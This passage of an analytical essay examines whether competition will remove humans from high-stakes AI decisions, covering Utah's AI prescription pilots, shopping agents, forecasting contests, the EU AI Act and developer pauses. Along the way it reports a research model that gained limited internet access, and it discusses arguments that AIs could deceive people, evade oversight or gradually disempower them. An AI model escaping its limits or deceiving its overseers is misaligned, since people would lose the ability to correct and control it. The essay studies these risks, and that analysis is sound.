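| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A random sample each month |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 500 patients | A sample each week |

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Doctronic's system could originally have left its first stage after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each drug group. If the groups are the nine classes on the original list, doctors must approve 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

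The office describes a general policy very close to the order claim. It is less willing to test a use of AI if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. But it refuses to reserve any decision for people permanently: "Nothing is excluded forever, but the evidence we require rises with the risk." Under this policy, a company can end the need for human approval by showing that its system works.

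In the first seven months after the launch, a doctor approved every Doctronic renewal before it went out, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The trial therefore shows that Utah intends to hand the decision to AI, but not yet that it will.

### The first five months

Doctronic's system recommended renewal for 72% of requests during the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second doctor. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. So for every 100 requests, the system would have renewed about two that neither doctor approved. Doctors also thought 31% of its refusals were unnecessary.

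These figures come from a small sample and from Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also relied on the information the system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the system failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, both doctors could easily approve a wrong renewal. According to the slides for the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is less reassuring if the doctors and the system all relied on the same incomplete record, as the Patriot batteries in Iraq did.

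The American College of Physicians similarly objected in June that agreement rates alone don't show that the system is safe to use without a doctor's approval. Doctronic has also advertised a much higher rate, telling Fortune (2026) that its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. The contract shows that this figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not from renewals.

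According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of Legion Health's decisions in the first stage and more than 99% in the second. Doctronic's contract requires it to measure agreement but sets no pass mark. Judged by the first doctor's verdict, Doctronic's early results would not meet Legion's standard for advancing.

About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When doctors and the system disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. But doctors were approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is little evidence of how safe the system would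 be without them. The office also had no robust evidence yet that the trial was benefiting patients.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal needs a fresh clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing without one may spend years on an outdated treatment.

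State officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the trial before its launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. This answers the worry about patient safety in the first stage, but not the objection to the later stages.

The Utah Office of AI Policy gave a better answer in its May memorandum, which compares the trial with ordinary practice. The office says that a doctor covering for a colleague often works through a queue of renewal requests with little review of recent test results. Most states also let pharmacists supply some drugs for a short time without the prescriber's approval. If the office is right, some of the human control that the board wants to protect already exists only in name. The office concedes that there is limited national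 data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

The memorandum also accepts the critics' point that in long-term illness, whether a drug is still suitable often depends on how the patient's blood tests and other measurements have changed, and that neither Surescripts nor a single chat reliably shows these changes. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full health record or arrange a free video appointment. It rejected that because it would make the service harder to use for people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask why if they decline.

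The office proposed stricter rules for some drugs. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any warning sign would send the case to a doctor. They would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a doctor. The laboratory requirement seems to conflict with the office's statement that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory tests.

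### Cost and liability

Doctronic bases its economic case on the harm done when people don't take their medicine. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States and costs the health system $100 billion. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals could prevent only some of that harm, since they don't make drugs cheaper.

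The $4 fee leaves little money for human review. If a doctor costs $150 an hour, two minutes of checking costs $5, which is more than the patient pays. Checking only one renewal in ten would cut the average cost to 50 cents per renewal. Doctronic therefore has a strong financial reason to reach the later stages, regardless of what its doctors find in the first stage.

Doctronic also had little reason to worry about expensive mistakes under its original terms of service, which claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. If a court had enforced the limit, Doctronic would have paid about 0.2% of the cost of a $100,000 injury. With s at 0.002 in the formula for the review threshold, even very dangerous renewals would not have been worth checking to the company. The state proposed removing both provisions from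 the trial. It now bars companies from broadly disclaiming liability and requires them to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to cover the risk themselves.

Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name, but the name alone doesn't show that a doctor made the decision. After the first stage, the named doctor may not see the case before the patient gets the drug. In the contract, Utah's licensing division agrees not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber, if they don't deal directly with the patient. Yet the state's FAQ describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". Patients can still sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful.

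### From renewals to first prescriptions

Since the launch, Utah has tightened the Doctronic trial while allowing AI to do more elsewhere. It removed flecainide from Doctronic's list, along with a headache drug containing butalbital, a sedative that can be addictive. It also set up a working group with the medical board.

Nolla Health launched its trial in September. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's system assesses adults' acne from photographs and medical information, then selects from treatments approved in advance. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. A mistaken acne cream will usually do much less harm than a mistaken blood thinner. Issuing these first prescriptions is riskier than renewing existing ones mainly because no clinician has examined the patient's skin first.

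AI may be allowed to make more of these decisions. In October Utah approved another company, August AI, to renew prescriptions, and the state's slides mention about 40 new proposals. Doctronic hopes to add some injections, including diabetes drugs. Doctors found its system overly cautious, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would give more patients their medicine on time, but it could let through more renewals that a doctor would refuse.

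Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, so it remains unclear whether Nolla's system needs federal approval as a medical device.

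### Agents with a wallet

Meta's Muse can send emails, book travel, fill out forms and make purchases (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta launches Muse AI in US*). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, CNA reported. This figure shows wide interest, but it does not measure how many of those people let Muse buy anything.

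Muse can keep comparing products after its user closes the app, but GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase needs separate approval, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card. Users must also give Muse separate permission to read an inbox. They can limit what it reads by giving it chosen messages instead of the whole inbox, as Bell explains in *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026).

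OpenAI's Dots also need their user's approval for every purchase. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the agent receives a token in place of the user's card details. Purchases keep the card's usual protection for eligible disputes, so users can recover some losses more easily than if the agent had sent a bank transfer. But someone who approved a purchase with a fingerprint may struggle to argue that it was unauthorised.

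Both agents fit the order claim because they search on their own and ask before paying. But both companies require approval for purchases of any size, whether $5 or $5,000.

Agents have improved greatly since Operator, but OpenAI still requires approval for orders, which now looks more like a choice than a necessity. This gives the persistence claim some support, although OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Fortune reported that OpenAI widened access to Dots on 2 December to include subscribers who pay $20 a month, although the wallet had started on the more expensive Pro plan in the United States.

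Most consumers say they don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money (Sataua, 2026, *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*). Their behavior may not match what they say, as happened with programmers who approved actions without looking closely. Steele reports that some retailers ban AI agents from their sites. OpenAI has responded with tools and guidance to help businesses accept purchases by agents.

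The main argument for these agents is that they save people time, but approving a purchase takes very little. Suppose a check takes five seconds of the user's time, worth 3 cents. If 1% of proposed purchases are wrong, and the user catches half of these errors and loses the full price of the rest, checking is worthwhile for purchases above $6. If the agent makes a hundred times fewer errors, that threshold rises to $600. Users would then have good reason to stop checking groceries but keep approving more expensive purchases, such as flights and furniture.

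## Whether competition will take people out of high-stakes decisions

Shoppers can keep approving an AI agent's expensive purchases indefinitely, because no rival gains from the few seconds each check takes. But companies and armies have rivals that may skip such checks to act faster. An organisation that wants to keep people in charge may then be unable to do so without falling behind.

### Why people might keep control

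Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. They call their forecast the median outcome and say they can't be certain of it.

"AI as Normal Technology," by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that safety slows adoption wherever errors could do serious harm. In earlier work, they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test. A tool from the health-software company Epic, which predicts a deadly reaction to infection called sepsis, looked accurate in internal tests but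 missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The example doesn't fit their argument well, though, because hospitals were using the tool despite the fault.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to keep control of AI out of self-interest, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Where other people would pay for a company's accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them pay for the harm they caused. Their modern example is driverless taxis, where Waymo, which was more cautious, outlasted Uber and Cruise.

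They admit that social media companies haven't faced the same discipline, because it is hard to prove that a recommendation harmed somebody. AI agents could cause some harms that are easy to trace and others that are hard to detect. A company can quickly link a deleted database to its agent, but a bank might never discover that its agent refuses one good applicant in fifty.

Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument doesn't cover Patriot or the attack drones in Ukraine, where pressure from an enemy did most to reduce human control. They also think that requiring human approval of every action removes so much of the benefit of automation that the person becomes a rubber stamp or the approach is "outcompeted by a less safe solution". They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and giving each system only the access it needs. On this view, people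 could still control a system that makes many high-stakes decisions by itself, which is a much weaker claim than the persistence claim.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool without reorganising a company first. This may also put pressure on defenders to act without human approval. If an attacker's agents can get through a network in minutes, a hospital that waits for a person to approve each countermeasure may lose its records.

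### Can AI outdo people who use AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI won't become much more capable than people working with AI. If they are right, a human supervisor will keep adding something useful. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, objects that this assumption is nearly true by definition, because any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. It gives chess as a counterexample. A person working with a computer was once thought to be stronger than a computer alone, but since about 2013 the person has added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute computers' success at chess to speed, which they think matters in few other fields.

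They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that chance decides much of what happens and that good forecasters already predict most of the rest.

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. People still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

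Bots did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer's cup, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. By late August, bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second. But a cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

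The best AI systems probably now match elite human forecasters on a separate benchmark, ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are much easier to answer from databases than the novel geopolitical questions the company's clients ask. Good Judgment has an interest in saying this because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is relevant here because Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was also about geopolitics. The Metaculus comparison has a similar weakness, since one typical question from the spring, according to Metaculus, was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver.

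*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is less clear how well AI can forecast what would follow *if* some event happened, which is what most decisions depend on. The prediction has held so far because matching people isn't meaningfully outperforming them, but it looks much less likely to keep holding than it did in 2025.

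Matching human accuracy may already be enough for AI to take over some decisions, because it is much cheaper. Astral Codex Ten paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and estimates that a human team would have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. If both are equally accurate, few customers will pay for the people. The human role would be safer if a skilled forecaster supervising a bot did better than the same bot alone, but comparing separate teams of people and bots doesn't test that.

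### How control could erode

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. If AI does the work, strikes become ineffective and people lose their wages. A state funded by taxes on AI companies also has less reason to listen to its citizens. Those companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse.

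Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition starts this process. Companies that keep strict human oversight may not survive, because they fall behind those that hand decisions to AI. They also expect firms to stop training people for work that AI is likely to take over, which would leave fewer people able to check what the AI does.

Competition might favour AI that people don't supervise. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argued that AI that acts would outcompete AI that only gives advice, because it doesn't have to wait for a person and can learn faster by choosing which data to collect and seeing what its actions lead to. The spread of coding agents since then fits his prediction well.

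Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues more generally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems are subject to natural selection, which happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how well they spread. Developers make many versions of a system, build new ones from old ones and keep those that perform best. Hendrycks fears that this process will favor systems that pursue their own advantage, including by deceiving people, even if no developer wants that.

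Put together, these arguments need five steps.

| Step | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| AI that acts alone gets more done for less money than AI that waits for people | People add something that the AI lacks |
| Organisations that keep people in high-stakes decisions lose to those that don't | Few decisions need a person, or the law binds every competitor |
| The AI systems that spread are those that need the least supervision | Buyers prefer systems they can control |
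| Institutions stop needing people's work and have less reason to serve them | Governments share out the wealth, and votes still count |
| People can't take control back | They notice in time and still have the power to act |

The second step is the weakest, because checking everything takes far more time than checking the decisions that matter. In Anthropic's usage data, only 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and each check takes two minutes. Checking every action would take about 33 hours of work a day, more than a small firm could afford. Checking only the eight that looked irreversible would take 16 minutes, and a rival that skipped those checks would gain almost nothing.

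There are good objections to this. Somebody has to pick out the eight dangerous actions, but at Knight Capital the danger lay in the total of millions of ordinary-looking trades. In air defence, the most dangerous decisions are also the ones that can't wait. Competition can also weaken the checks that remain, as it did at the software company where doubling output also doubled the reviewers' workload.

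Another reply is that competition rewards short-term results. Suppose dropping a check exposes a company to a disaster that happens once in 50 years on average. The company has about an 82% chance of getting through a decade unharmed, and it has lower costs than its careful rivals in the meantime. This is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poorly controlled AI is bad business, because that argument is strongest when errors are frequent. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that developers who care about safety may also rush, because they want the first very powerful system to be a safe one.

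Hendrycks's comparison with evolution is also incomplete. Dog breeders select for obedience, and companies could do the same by buying only AI systems they can reliably stop. Whether they will again depends on the second step, since a buyer under heavy pressure may prefer a system that gets more done.

As for the last step, American officials took back control of Patriot's launches, and California took Cruise's taxis off the road. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that neither government depended on the machine for its income. A little evidence suggests that economies are starting to depend less on people's work. The International Business Times reported that employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which put the year on course to be the first below half since records began in 1929. But that share can fall for many reasons besides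 AI, and American workers still earn trillions of dollars a year.

How fast AI improves also matters. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption. But the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to start improving itself within 2 to 10 years, and to become so capable that arguments based on slow adoption no longer matter. If that happens, organisations might have to decide what to hand over to AI long before they have years of safety records.

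### What law and insurance can change

The review threshold is the size of possible loss above which a human check is worthwhile. Competition and better technology can raise it by making errors rarer, making delay more expensive, or letting losses fall on other people. Law and insurance can counteract each of these, but to different degrees.

When a machine makes fewer errors, a human check prevents less harm, and dropping it may be sensible. The law can still require a company to prove the improvement first, as California did with driverless taxis, or to keep the check anyway. Insurers can charge more for a system without a good record. The hardest case is a flaw shared by millions of copies of the same agent. Each customer faces a tiny chance of a small loss, and nobody weighing their own risk counts the total damage if all the copies fail on the same day.

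Delay does harm partly because of physical limits and partly because rivals act faster. No law can slow down a missile or give a patient in cardiac arrest more time. But a trader loses money by waiting mainly because other traders don't wait, so a rule that slows all of them can make waiting cheap. A company that slows down alone gets no such benefit, and insurance can't help much with losses to faster rivals either. Taxes can help. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employers pay social security contributions for human workers and face few similar costs for AI. Changing that would make human checks relatively cheaper.

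Who bears the loss depends mostly on law and insurance. Suppose an AI agent's action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and a $1,000 check would catch half of such errors. The check prevents $50,000 of expected harm. But if the company has only $10 million, it can't lose more than that, so the check is worth $500 to it and it won't pay. If the law requires insurance for the full amount, a fair premium for the risk is $100,000 without the check and $50,000 with it, so the company saves money by paying for the check.

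Insurance can keep people in high-stakes decisions only if the insurer can tell whether a company's human checks are real, and if the harm can be traced to the company. It also fails for disasters too large for any insurer to cover. It puts little pressure on armies, because the families of people killed by mistake in another country can rarely make the attacker pay compensation.

### The EU's oversight duty

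The European Union has written human oversight into law, but companies don't have to comply yet. The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" uses. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

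The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee these systems be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. For software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

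Apart from that rule, Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to supervise the system, and a company can comply without a person approving each decision. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. Students in Skitka and colleagues' flight simulator study knew their computer aid could be wrong but usually followed its mistaken advice anyway. A regulator could learn more by checking whether overseers reject the right cases.

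These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation of 8 July, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the human-oversight obligations for the first group are otherwise unchanged.

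One official reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies that write them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that talk of "protecting Europe's competitiveness" also surrounded the change. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the amendment allowed more time without fixing this.

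Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the AI Act as an example of the rules that slow AI down where mistakes could do serious harm. The postponement doesn't refute them, because the duty remains in the law, but companies in Europe can use such systems without meeting it for at least another year.

### What AI developers did in 2026

AI developers face some of the fiercest competition, and whether to train a more powerful model is a high-stakes decision. In 2026, two of the leading companies showed that they could stop training such models, at least briefly.

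OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. People therefore still supervise these models and can stop them, provided somebody notices the problem in time.

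Anthropic went further in one respect, because it acted without an incident forcing it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. Smaller-scale research continues. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

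In February, Anthropic dropped its earlier, firmer commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in November when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it has shown, but it no longer has to. A commitment is most useful when a pause would hurt the company, for example when a rival is about to overtake it.

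These pauses are evidence that competition does not make restraint impossible. They only weakly suggest that restraint will last, because the longer one was over within weeks and neither company is known to have lost its position by pausing. A better test would be a developer that stayed paused while a competitor pulled ahead.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Its models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft hasn't used the draft in training yet, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The company will face pressure to relax the code if customers start to prefer a rival's model that finishes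 more tasks by bending the rules.

The main argument for an international agreement is that a promise by one company does nothing to slow its rivals. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a British AI law.

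An agreement that bound the main competitors could make human checks much less of a disadvantage, because none of them would fall behind by waiting. A statement of principle wouldn't do that unless countries could verify that the others kept to it. They would also have to agree on whether "control" means approving a decision or only being able to switch the machine off. Britain's position isn't yet clear, since it reportedly resisted binding rules at the UN talks on autonomous weapons in November.
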